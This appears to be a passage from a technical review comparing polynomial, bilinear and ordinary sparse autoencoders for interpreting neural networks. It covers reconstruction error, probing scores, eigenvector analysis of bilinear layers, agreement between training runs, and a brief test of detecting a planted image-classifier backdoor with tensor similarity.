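The measure can be small even when the interaction is substantial. For f = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5 z₁z₂ at (2, 3), the four subsets of latents give outputs of 0, 2, 3 and 8, which have a variance of 8.69. The interaction contributes 3 of the 8 units when both latents are present, but it accounts for only 0.56 of the variance, so the measure is 6.5%.

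Across 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the median share left unexplained by the additive formula was always above zero but often small. Ma and colleagues compared the SAE's contributions with random rotations that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The SAE's contributions were closer to additive in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the formula left 2.2% unexplained with the SAE's latents and 12.0% with the rotated ones. This is evidence for using ordinary SAE latents as units of analysis, even though their decoder contains no interaction terms.

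Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Using the same number of random triples instead of pairs gave worse predictions, so the gain was not just due to extra coefficients. The share that pairs leave unexplained is less certain, because it still changed by about 21% when the number of subsets used for fitting rose from 224 to 256.

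Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added new directions to the activation instead of removing existing contributions. They tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the pairwise formula left 39%. When they removed only half of each contribution, the additive formula fit better in eight of nine settings, as one would expect for smaller changes if the model's response is smooth.

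PolySAE's interaction coefficients describe how latents combine to rebuild an activation, and they are the same for every input. The coefficients that Ma and colleagues fit describe how the rest of the model responds, and they hold for one prompt, one behaviour and one way of choosing subsets. Fitting them takes hundreds of partial runs of the model for each prompt. Either kind of interaction can occur without the other, since a linear decoder's latents can interact strongly in later layers, and a direction that PolySAE's interaction terms add can have no effect on those layers.

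## Training comparisons: reconstruction error and probing on language models

An interaction term is worth adding to a decoder if it makes the reconstruction more accurate or the latents more useful. Researchers have tested both by training polynomial decoders on language models and comparing them with ordinary SAEs. The possible gain in accuracy depends on how much error ordinary SAEs leave and what kind.

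### The error that ordinary SAEs leave

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error into two parts. They ran published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted the best linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂. They call the part this map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

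The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant.

A nonlinear decoder might seem suited to removing the nonlinear error, which more atoms cannot reduce. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part is harder to describe with atoms. New SAEs trained on the two parts left 59% of the variance of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and the latents trained on the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test.

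Engels and colleagues suspect that SAEs create most of the nonlinear error by inaccurately estimating the features they have learned. To test this, they treated one SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, so that they knew the true features, and added random noise at different points. Their estimate of the error introduced by the SAE correlated strongly with noise added to its output (0.90) and only weakly with noise added to its input (0.14). Another result fits less well with this explanation, because a slower search for better codes, using the same atoms, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

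The split into linear and nonlinear error cannot measure what a polynomial decoder would gain, because "nonlinear" here describes how the error depends on the activation, not on the code. For the points (t, t²), the error of a linear decoder with one latent is the part of the activation perpendicular to the best line. This is a linear function of the activation, so all of the error counts as linear, yet a quadratic decoder removes all of it. Measuring the gain requires training the polynomial decoder.

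### PolySAE: similar error, better probing

Koromilas and colleagues trained 12 matched pairs of PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs, using four language models and three sparsity rules (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training). BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. Matryoshka training also requires smaller, nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents and a sparsity setting of 64.

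They measured how useful the latents were by probing, which means predicting a label from the code. The six tasks covered occupations in biographies, news topics, the language of parliamentary speeches, programming languages, and the sentiment and product category of Amazon reviews. For each task, they picked the latent whose average value differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to that latent alone. The F1 score combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

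They also reported how much the score rises when the classifier uses five latents. The last column of this table is the first score plus that rise. Each cell lists the SAE first and PolySAE second.

| Model | Sparsity rule | Mean squared error | F1, one latent | F1, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 0.52, 0.55 | 67.1, 77.9 | 82.3, 84.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | BatchTopK | 0.53, 0.54 | 65.7, 78.0 | 79.3, 84.5 |
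| GPT-2 Small | Matryoshka | 0.60, 0.58 | 65.7, 77.7 | 79.9, 84.5 |
| Pythia-410M | TopK | 0.03, 0.04 | 71.2, 77.0 | 81.4, 86.8 |
| Pythia-410M | BatchTopK | 0.03, 0.04 | 65.0, 77.3 | 77.1, 88.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Matryoshka | 0.04, 0.04 | 64.2, 74.6 | 74.9, 85.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 0.23, 0.23 | 75.9, 81.9 | 86.1, 88.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | BatchTopK | 0.22, 0.23 | 64.6, 76.4 | 74.3, 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Matryoshka | 0.24, 0.23 | 64.4, 72.1 | 75.5, 86.4 |
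| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 1.59, 1.65 | 67.7, 68.4 | 84.6, 77.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 1.58, 1.68 | 64.8, 69.4 | 77.4, 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 1.69, 1.64 | 60.9, 65.6 | 72.1, 75.3 |

Errors can be compared only within a row, because the models' activations differ in scale. PolySAE's error was higher in seven pairs, equal in two and lower in three, and all three improvements came with Matryoshka training. PolySAE can match any ordinary SAE by setting its interaction terms to zero, so the higher errors come from training, not from a limit of the decoder.

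The differences in reconstruction error hardly affected the language models' predictions. Koromilas and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured cross-entropy recovery, the share of the model's predictive performance that is preserved. The two designs' scores were within 0.003 of each other in every pair, and all scores were between 0.969 and 0.993.

When the classifier used one latent, probing improved in every pair, by 8.3 points on average. The gain shrank as the models got larger, from 11.7 points on GPT-2 Small to 9.5 on Pythia-410M, 8.5 on Pythia-1.4B and 3.3 on Gemma-2-2B, although four models are too few to establish a trend. Identifying the language of a speech improved by about 16 points on average, and the other five tasks by about 7. On Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, language identification rose from 68.3 to 92.8 while sentiment fell from 71.1 to 56.4.

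When probes use five latents instead of one, PolySAE's average lead over the ordinary SAE falls to 5.5 points. For TopK alone, the lead falls from 5.8 points to 0.8, and on Gemma-2-2B the ordinary SAE is ahead by 7. PolySAE's score rises less than the SAE's when latents are added, which Koromilas and colleagues interpret as a sign that PolySAE concentrates each concept in fewer latents. Such concentration helps someone who wants to read latents one at a time. But in the TopK dictionaries, four more SAE latents supplied most of the information that a single one lacked.

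PolySAE also led across a range of sparsity settings and dictionary sizes from about 2,000 to 16,000 latents. Its lead grew as more latents were active, and its scores depended less on dictionary size.

#### What better probing says about curvature

The classifier takes only the code as input, so it never uses the interaction terms in PolySAE's decoder. These terms can improve probing only by changing which directions the encoder learns. Koromilas and colleagues propose a way this could happen. If the interaction terms account for how a concept varies with context, one latent can represent the concept in every context, instead of many latents each representing it in one.

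These results do not require curved features. The six tasks concern broad categories rather than positions along a curve, such as years or temperatures. If PolySAE captured much curvature that ordinary SAEs miss, we would also expect its reconstruction error to be lower, but it was never lower with TopK or BatchTopK.

How the latent is chosen may also affect the scores. Suppose latent A is 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, while latent B averages 10 on positives and 8 on negatives, with a lot of overlap. The rule picks B because its averages differ by 2 and A's by only 1, although A is a perfect classifier. A dictionary can therefore score better because its latents have more similar scales, even if its best latent for the task is no better.

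#### The missing linear control

Besides adding products, PolySAE factorises the linear decoder into C₁Uᵀ. This adds no expressive power, but it can change the result of training. For example, every atom depends on C₁, so one update to C₁ moves all 16,384 atoms.

Koromilas and colleagues tested parts of the design on GPT-2 Small. The first row below is the ordinary TopK SAE from the main comparison.

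| Decoder | Decoder parameters | Mean squared error | F1, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 12.6 million | 0.52 | 67.1 |
| Polynomial, full rank | 37.7 million | 0.58 | 76.0 |
| Polynomial, low rank | 13.3 million | 0.53 | 75.0 |
| Polynomial, low rank, orthonormal U (PolySAE) | 13.3 million | 0.55 | 77.9 |

The low-rank version has about a third of the parameters of the full-rank one and loses only one point, which supports the choice of 64 shared terms. Orthonormality then adds 2.9 points. Orthonormality only restricts the weights, so it cannot add expressive power, and the gain must come from how training proceeds or which solution it tends to reach.

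All three polynomial decoders include products, so the table cannot separate the effect of products from the effect of factorisation. A run that kept C₁ and the orthonormal U but fixed λ₂ and λ₃ at zero could separate them, but none of the published probing scores comes from such a run. A score of about 67 would indicate that the products account for the improvement, and a score of about 78 that they contribute almost nothing to it.

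#### Distances between classes

Koromilas and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance as a second measure of how well latents separate classes. For one latent, this is the average distance that its values on one class would have to move to match its values on the other. If a latent is always 0 on one class and always 1 on the other, the distance is 1. They report distances 2 to 10 times as large for PolySAE.

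The Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the latents. Multiplying every latent by 3 and dividing every atom by 3 leaves an ordinary SAE's reconstruction unchanged but triples the distances. Koromilas and colleagues mention no correction for this, and PolySAE's design could easily lead to larger latents. U has 16,384 rows and 768 orthonormal columns, so its rows have a typical length of 0.22. If C₁ preserved lengths, the atoms would be equally short, and the latents would have to be about 4.6 times as large as in an SAE with atoms of length one. The actual factor depends on the trained C₁.

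The published distances suggest that scale accounts for much of the difference under TopK. If PolySAE's latents were simply larger, its distances would exceed the SAE's by the same factor on every task, and the factor is nearly constant within each model. Across the six tasks, it ranges from 3.3 to 3.5 for Pythia-410M, from 4.5 to 4.9 for Pythia-1.4B, and from 2.3 to 2.6 for Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-2B, the distances more than doubled even for occupations and sentiment, where F1 fell by 5 and 7 points.

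Scale alone cannot explain the results for the other sparsity rules. With BatchTopK on Pythia-410M, the factor ranged from about 4 to 15 across tasks. Dividing each latent's distance by its standard deviation would make the comparison more informative.

### Feature Integration Spaces: a gain that is mostly linear

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used a related decoder for layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B and did measure its linear and nonlinear parts separately. The dictionary had 50,000 latents, and the decoder added three outputs together:

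1. The ordinary SAE reconstruction.
2. A second linear function of the latents.
3. A nonlinear correction based on products of latents.

For the correction, each latent i has a learned vector v_i with 300 entries. In each of the 300 positions, the decoder computes

½ [(Σ v_i z_i)² − Σ (v_i z_i)²]

which is the sum of the products of all pairs. If two latents contribute 2 and 3, for example, the result is ½ (25 − 13) = 6. Subtracting the squares leaves only genuine interactions, whereas PolySAE keeps the squares. But the 300 results then pass through a small network with a ReLU, so the complete decoder is not a polynomial.

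In the first experiment, Claflin trained an SAE, kept only its 250 largest latents for each token, and trained the other two parts to predict the remaining error. The error on new data fell 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. The linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction, measured by size.

In the second experiment, Claflin trained all three parts together with 1,024 active latents. The error was 0.162, 41% lower than the 0.275 for an SAE. Claflin also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part achieves about a sixth of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. However, most of that overlaps with the linear part's improvement, so adding it to the linear part increases the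 reduction by only one percentage point.

The large linear gain is puzzling because the sum of two linear functions of the same code is also linear, so an ordinary SAE decoder could represent both with one matrix. The gain probably comes from differences in training. In the first experiment, the SAE had not learned to work with only 250 latents, and a second linear function can partly correct for that. In the second, training used only five million tokens, and splitting a decoder into two matrices can change how fast it learns. The comparison also depends heavily on the baseline, since the first SAE's error before Claflin cut it to 250 latents was 0.136, lower than the joint model's 0.162.

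Claflin also found that the jointly trained latents formed two groups. Those with small weights in the SAE decoder seemed to specialise in the other two parts, which made up a larger share of their total weight. That larger share is partly arithmetic, because a smaller SAE decoder weight raises the other parts' share of the total.

Claflin also tested for interactions in the model's behaviour by training a second SAE on the 300 product terms and choosing the latent that responded most strongly to combinations of formality and emotion in the input. Fixing that latent at different values changed the model's scores for formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because the latent was picked from 7,500 candidates. The latent's meaning is also unclear, since second-stage latents generally responded most strongly to words like "that" and to closing brackets.

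### Bilinear autoencoders: lower error in product space

Dooms and colleagues compared the three versions of their bilinear autoencoder on the even-numbered layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The quadratic version consistently had the lowest error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic one. They conclude that language models contain many multi-dimensional structures that atomic latents miss.

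One would also expect this order from the number of weights. With 8,192 latents, the atomic version has about 17 million weights for its products. The composite version has about 34 million because it uses twice as many products, and the quadratic version adds another 134 million to mix them. A comparison with equal numbers of weights would show how much of the improvement comes from combining products within a latent.

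The 2025 experiments of Dooms and Gauderis are more informative on this point because they hold the number of products fixed. Mixing 16,384 products into 2,048 latents gave a lower error than using each product as a separate latent, except in the first few layers. The mixing matrix doubled the number of weights, but the code was an eighth as long.

Gemma-3-1B gave results similar to those on Qwen3.5-0.8B, but errors on Llama-3.2-1B were much higher, both for the bilinear autoencoders and for an ordinary SAE. Llama's activations are twice as wide, so they have four times as many pairwise products, but the number of latents stayed the same. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis had found errors about 20% higher on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M than on Qwen3 in equivalent setups.

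#### Comparing errors in x and in x xᵀ

SAEs reconstruct x and bilinear autoencoders reconstruct x xᵀ, so their errors aren't directly comparable. To compare them, Dooms and colleagues computed the matrix x̂ x̂ᵀ from the reconstruction x̂ of a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, then measured that matrix's distance from x xᵀ. By this measure, bilinear autoencoders had lower errors in most layers and versions.

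The conversion roughly doubles small relative errors. If x̂ = x + e, then

x̂ x̂ᵀ = x xᵀ + x eᵀ + e xᵀ + e eᵀ

The error e appears in two large terms, one for each factor. When e is perpendicular to x, their combined squared size is 2‖x‖²‖e‖². Dividing by ‖x‖⁴ gives twice the relative squared error in x, so an error of 5% in x becomes about 10% in the products. The longest run by Dooms and Gauderis, on 256 million tokens, reached a product error of 0.14, which corresponds to about 7% error in x.

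Even with this conversion, the comparison favours the bilinear autoencoder in one respect. Its output can be any weighted sum of its atoms, while the SAE's converted output is always the product of one vector with itself. Suppose the only information available to each decoder is that an activation lies on a unit circle. As in the earlier circle example, the bilinear decoder's best fixed output has an error of 0.5, while the SAE's best converted output has an average error of 0.75.

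Both errors are also relative to the target's total size, not its variance. If half of an activation's squared length comes from a component that is constant across tokens, a decoder that always returns this component has a relative error of only 50%, although it explains none of the variation. Engels and colleagues measured unexplained variance, which does not have this problem, so their percentages are on a different scale.

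#### Hard and soft sparsity

The greater difficulty in comparing them is that the TopK baseline describes each token with 32 nonzero numbers, while the bilinear autoencoder can use nearly all of its 8,192 latents. Most of the latents' values are small, but they can still improve the reconstruction.

Dooms and Gauderis measured how sparsity affects reconstruction error on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. Raising the penalty weight α from 0 to 0.1 reduced the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the error, but raising it further increased the error. For comparison, normally distributed random values have a density of about 0.8. Mixing latents improved the trade-off between sparsity and error, but ordering them by importance worsened it. Even at α = 1, about 2% of latents stayed dense.

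A latent with equal values on a fraction f of tokens and zero elsewhere has a density of roughly √f, so a density of 0.2 corresponds to activity on about 4% of tokens. If all 16,384 latents behaved this way, about 700 would be active on each token. A TopK SAE of the same size with 50 active latents per token would be much sparser, with a density of about 0.05.

An experiment with TopK, a hard cutoff on active latents, supports this estimate. Dooms and Gauderis had to keep more than 500 latents per token in a TopK bilinear autoencoder to match the error of their other versions, while their ordinary SAE baseline used 50. The lower error of bilinear autoencoders is therefore evidence that the products of activations can be compressed well, but not that they have a sparser description than the activations themselves. Testing that would require plotting error against the number of active latents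 for both designs.

Because X̂ cannot replace an activation directly, Dooms and colleagues report no cross-entropy recovery. They leave probing to future work, so their experiments include neither of PolySAE's main measures of usefulness.

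## Reading the weights: spectra, interaction strengths and agreement between runs

The interactions in a trained polynomial decoder are fixed numbers, so researchers can study them without running text through the model. The tools come from earlier work on bilinear layers, which are parts of a neural network rather than dictionaries for its activations.

### Bilinear layers

A gated linear unit computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), where σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out σ and computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit Lee Sharkey with the suggestion, made in 2023, that such layers are intrinsically interpretable, because linear operations with a three-index tensor describe them completely. Their method has four steps:

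1. Write entry a of the layer's output as (w_a · x)(v_a · x), where w_a and v_a are rows of W and V. The product x_i x_j has the weight w_ai v_aj, and all these weights together form the tensor.
2. Choose an output direction u. The output along u is the quadratic form xᵀQx, where Q = Σ u_a w_a v_aᵀ.
3. Replace Q with its symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ). This leaves xᵀQx unchanged, because x_i x_j and x_j x_i are the same number.
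4. Find the eigenvectors e_i and eigenvalues λ_i of the symmetric matrix. The output along u is then Σ λ_i (e_i · x)².

For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity and let V have rows (1, 4) and (0, 1). For x = (3, 1), Wx is (3, 1) and Vx is (7, 1), so the layer's output is (21, 1). The dot product of this output with u = (1, 1) is 22. The matrix Q has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), and its symmetric part has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The eigenvectors of the symmetric part are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. The squared projections of x onto them are 8 and 2, and weighting these by the eigenvalues gives the same result, 3 × 8 − 1 × 2 = 22.

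Step 3 is essential here because all eigenvectors of the original Q point along (1, 0), and one direction cannot describe the whole form. Changing u to (1, −1) changes both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues, because the symmetric matrix then has rows (1, 2) and (2, −1).

Steps 3 and 4 work equally well for a bilinear autoencoder, since each of its latents is already a quadratic form xᵀW_i x.

### Results on handwritten digits

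Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on image classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They set u to each digit's output weights. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large. The first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to signs of another digit, such as an upward curve in the top right corner.

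A few eigenvectors account for most of the accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors are also fairly stable, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs that started from different random weights.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. A classifier must output "true" if an image resembles one particular handwritten 1 or that image's negative, and "false" otherwise. Other researchers had combined several methods to work out this rule from an ordinary network, with access to the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was sufficient for the task. One eigenvector covers both cases because squaring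 ignores the sign of e · x. This rule suits the method unusually well because it is almost a quadratic form.

The weights can also reveal flaws. In a classifier trained without added noise, some eigenvectors had large weights at the edge of the image, on pixels that fewer than 1% of the examples use. Without running the classifier, Pearce and colleagues used these weights to design a pattern confined to the edge. Adding the pattern to images caused more errors than adding a scrambled version of it.

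Interpreting a single eigenvector in isolation can still be misleading. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues noted that the images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue probably cancels this response. Another eigenvector for the same digit represents 1s with two slants, one in its positive part and one in its negative part.

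Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are also perpendicular to one another, but the features behind them may not be. Suppose a form is (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)², where w₁ and w₂ are unit vectors 45 degrees apart. One eigenvector then points halfway between them, and the other is perpendicular to it. These eigenvectors span the same plane as w₁ and w₂, but neither matches an original feature. The same problem affects composite latents in a bilinear autoencoder.

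### Interactions between SAE latents in a language model

A layer in the middle of a language model has no obvious list of output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs trained on the layer's inputs and outputs. If Q is the symmetric matrix for one output latent's encoder direction, and d_j and d_k are the atoms of two input latents, then d_jᵀQd_k measures how strongly the two input latents jointly drive the output latent. This number depends only on weights.

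Their main example, which they describe as cherry-picked, comes from a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories. One output latent responds to negations such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of words like "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions are between input latents that favour negative words and input latents for negations. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so both must be active for the output latent to activate. In effect, the layer detects that a negation is about to reverse a negative sentiment.

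The spectrum fits this "both" condition. A product of two quantities detects when both are present and, as shown earlier, is a difference of two squares, so a latent of this type should have one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size. The observed outliers were 0.62 and −0.66. Using only the two corresponding eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues approximated the latent's values with a correlation of 0.66, rising to 0.76 for large values. A correlation of 0.66 explains less than half of the variance, so the explanation captures the main mechanism but leaves out a good deal.

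They then examined many latents in three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where an output latent was active, its top eigenvector alone gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most latents. The approximation was generally worse on inputs where the latent was inactive.

These results depend heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one layer, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's tensor was the same in all five cases, so the increase in correlation came entirely from the output directions the SAEs had learned. Whether a spectrum is simple therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and a standard measure such as reconstruction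 error may not predict it.

The method also requires a network with bilinear layers, which few existing models have. In small models, replacing the usual layers with bilinear ones raises the loss only slightly. Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a gated unit common in current models, when both models were trained on the same data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted TinyLlama-1.1B, an existing model, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05. Bilinear autoencoders don't have this requirement because they need only activations, which can come from any network.

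### The rank of a bilinear autoencoder's latents

Dooms and colleagues computed the spectrum of every latent in two bilinear autoencoders trained on layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the composite version, which limits how many products each latent can mix, five dimensions capture most latents well. Many need only one, and a long tail needs more. In the quadratic version, which has no such limit, latents consistently have high rank.

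The effective rank, (Σ|λ|)² / Σλ², is one summary of a spectrum. It equals 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and n if n eigenvalues have the same magnitude and the rest are zero. For the worked example with eigenvalues 3 and −1, it is 16/10 = 1.6, which is below 2 because the first eigenvalue is larger in magnitude.

Both autoencoders were trained on the same activations, and the quadratic one reconstructs them better. The difference in rank therefore comes from the constraint and not from the activations. Dooms and colleagues likewise conclude that low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless training explicitly requires it. The number of dimensions in a latent therefore does not measure how many dimensions a concept has inside the language model.

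The constraint affects the composite spectra in two opposite ways. It allows each latent about 16 products on average, each with its own mixing weight. A product has rank at most two, so a latent with only two products needs at most four dimensions. If training gives most latents one or two products, those latents must have low rank. But the remaining weights must then go to other latents, which will have many dimensions unless most of those weights are tiny. A long tail of multi-dimensional latents could appear even if every concept lay along a line.

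Still, training did not have to produce such simple latents. If a latent mixed 16 unrelated products equally, it would have about 32 equal-sized eigenvalues, and the top five would make up only 16% of the total. Either training distributes the products very unevenly, or the products within a latent overlap or differ greatly in weight. Varying the limit would help to separate these effects. If five dimensions were still enough after the limit doubled, that number would be better evidence about the activations. Dooms and colleagues did not vary their constraints systematically.

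### Agreement between training runs

If the latents correspond to real parts of the network's representation, separate training runs should find similar ones. Researchers usually check this for SAEs by comparing atoms or activations. For a bilinear autoencoder, the weights give an exact answer because reconstruction is a linear operation on X. Let M be the matrix whose i-th row lists the entries of W_i. The reconstruction is X̂ = AX, with A = MᵀM and X written as one long list. Dooms and Gauderis compare two autoencoders by

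global similarity = 2⟨A, A′⟩ / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

This equals 1 only if the two autoencoders reconstruct every input identically. The order of the latents does not affect it. ⟨A, A′⟩ is the sum of the squared overlaps ⟨W_i, W′_j⟩² over all pairs of latents, so it can be computed without building A, which would have about a trillion entries for activations with 1,024 entries.

A second score compares individual latents. It pairs each latent i in one run with a different latent π(i) in the other, choosing the pairing with the largest total overlap. The score is the share of all overlap that falls on these pairs:

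latent similarity = √(Σ ⟨W_i, W′_π(i)⟩²) / √(Σ ⟨W_i, W′_j⟩²)

The upper sum runs over matched pairs and the lower sum over all pairs. The published results are as follows.

| Runs compared | Global similarity | Latent similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dooms and Gauderis, different random seeds | Above 99% | Not reported |
| Dooms and Gauderis, different sparsity penalties | 98% at comparable sparsity | 50–60% |
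| Dooms and colleagues, different sparsity penalties | Above 90% at similar sparsity | 15–50% |

The two papers define latent similarity differently, so their values are not comparable. In the 2025 experiments, an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 65–80%, because its latents overlap. Against that ceiling, a score of 50–60% is moderately high. Global similarity fell considerably when Dooms and Gauderis compared the densest autoencoder with the sparsest. In the 2026 experiments, composite latents varied the most.

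The global figures are far above the similarity of about 3% expected between two random sets of 16,384 dimensions within the 524,800 available. But any method that reliably finds the directions of greatest variation would also produce high agreement. Principal component analysis would score close to 100% on enough data, although its components are often hard to interpret. The result shows that training is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

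Two runs can also learn the same overall subspace but find different shapes within it. Suppose one run learns the latents x₁² and x₂², and another learns (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. Both reconstruct the same part of X, so their global similarity is 100%, but their latent similarity is 71%. A researcher would find two separate directions in the first run and a circle and a hyperbola in the second, and would have no reason to prefer either description based on the weights alone.

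Dooms and Gauderis argue that consistency of the whole matters more than consistency of the latents, since an analysis of a linear model rarely depends on the choice of basis. This is reasonable for calculations that use the whole map A, but less convincing when a person inspects latents one at a time, because changing the sparsity penalty changes the latents. Dooms and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest asking which decomposition is most interpretable at a competitive reconstruction error, rather than which one is true.

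The 2026 paper's formula for the global score uses the matrix K = MMᵀ, which contains the overlaps between latents of the same run, in place of A. If the latents in each run have unit norm and do not overlap, K is the identity matrix in both runs and the score is 1, even if the runs have nothing in common. The printed formula for individual latents, ‖MᵀPM′‖ / ‖M′ᵀM′‖ with P as the pairing, has the same defect. The 2026 figures therefore support the conclusion only if the code computes what the text describes. The 2025 global formula uses A and does not have this defect.

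Both papers also compute the overlap between two products as (l · l′)(r · r′), without first making the matrices symmetric. If one run learns l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) and another learns the same vectors swapped, both latents equal x₁x₂, but this formula gives an overlap of zero. The agreement between individual latents could therefore be higher than reported. The effect on the global score must be small, at least across seeds, because that score was already above 99%.

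### Comparing whole networks

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, correct for such exchanges and extend the comparison to networks with several bilinear layers. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine between two networks' tensors A and B:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩_G / (‖A‖_G ‖B‖_G)

Here ⟨A, B⟩_G is the average inner product between the two networks' outputs when the input entries are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. This average has an exact formula in terms of the weights, so the calculation requires no data. For two quadratic forms with symmetric matrices Q and R, it is

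2⟨Q, R⟩ + tr(Q) tr(R)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For x₁² and x₂², the first term is zero and the second is 1. Each form has an inner product of 3 with itself, so their similarity is 1/3. A plain comparison of the two matrices would give 0. The measure gives a positive value because both forms tend to be larger for longer inputs.

In the 2 × 2 layer from the start of this section, exchanging W and V leaves the function unchanged. The cosine between the weights before and after the exchange is only 0.2, but their tensor similarity is exactly 1.

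The full tensor of a deep network is too large to build, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two networks one layer at a time. At each layer, they compute how strongly the units of one network overlap with those of the other, and use the result in the next layer. They make each layer's tensor symmetric separately, because doing this for the whole network at once would destroy the layered structure that makes the calculation feasible. A similarity score of 1 still guarantees that the two functions are the same up to a positive factor, but networks that compute the same function can now score below 1. For example, one network could compute x₁² and x₂² and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both return x₁²x₂², but their first layers have no overlap, so their similarity score is 0.

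Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the measure could detect a hidden change in a network. They trained a one-layer classifier on photographs of house numbers, then introduced a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelling those images 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on unmarked test images was still 81%. For each measure, they calculated how much more similar saved versions of the network were when they came from the same side of the change than when they came from opposite sides.

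| Measure | Gap between within-period and across-period similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on unmarked images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on marked images showed the change most clearly, but it requires knowing about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity required no images, and restricting it to single outputs showed which digit had changed. But using it to detect backdoors requires an earlier version of the network for comparison and a way to tell a backdoor from ordinary learning.

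The measure also tracked gradual changes. In a network that learned addition modulo 113, it showed that the weights kept reorganizing after accuracy on new examples was perfect. In a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and no MLP layers, it distinguished periods of training that other measures did not clearly separate.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared networks rather than dictionaries, but their measure applies directly to a bilinear autoencoder, because X̂ is a quadratic function of x. Its main weakness would be that it assumes normally distributed inputs. Activations from a language model are far from independent random numbers, so two dictionaries could differ mainly on inputs that never occur. The measure does not apply to PolySAE as a whole, because PolySAE's encoder uses ReLU and TopK.

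### PolySAE's interaction strengths and co-occurrence

PolySAE's decoder weights are readable even though its encoder is not polynomial. Koromilas and colleagues define the interaction strength of latents i and j as λ₂‖B_ij‖, the length of the vector λ₂B_ij. In the toy PolySAE with two latents, λ₂ is 0.5 and B₁₂ is (0.24, 0), so the strength is 0.12, which is half the size of the full coefficient on the two latents' product in the output.

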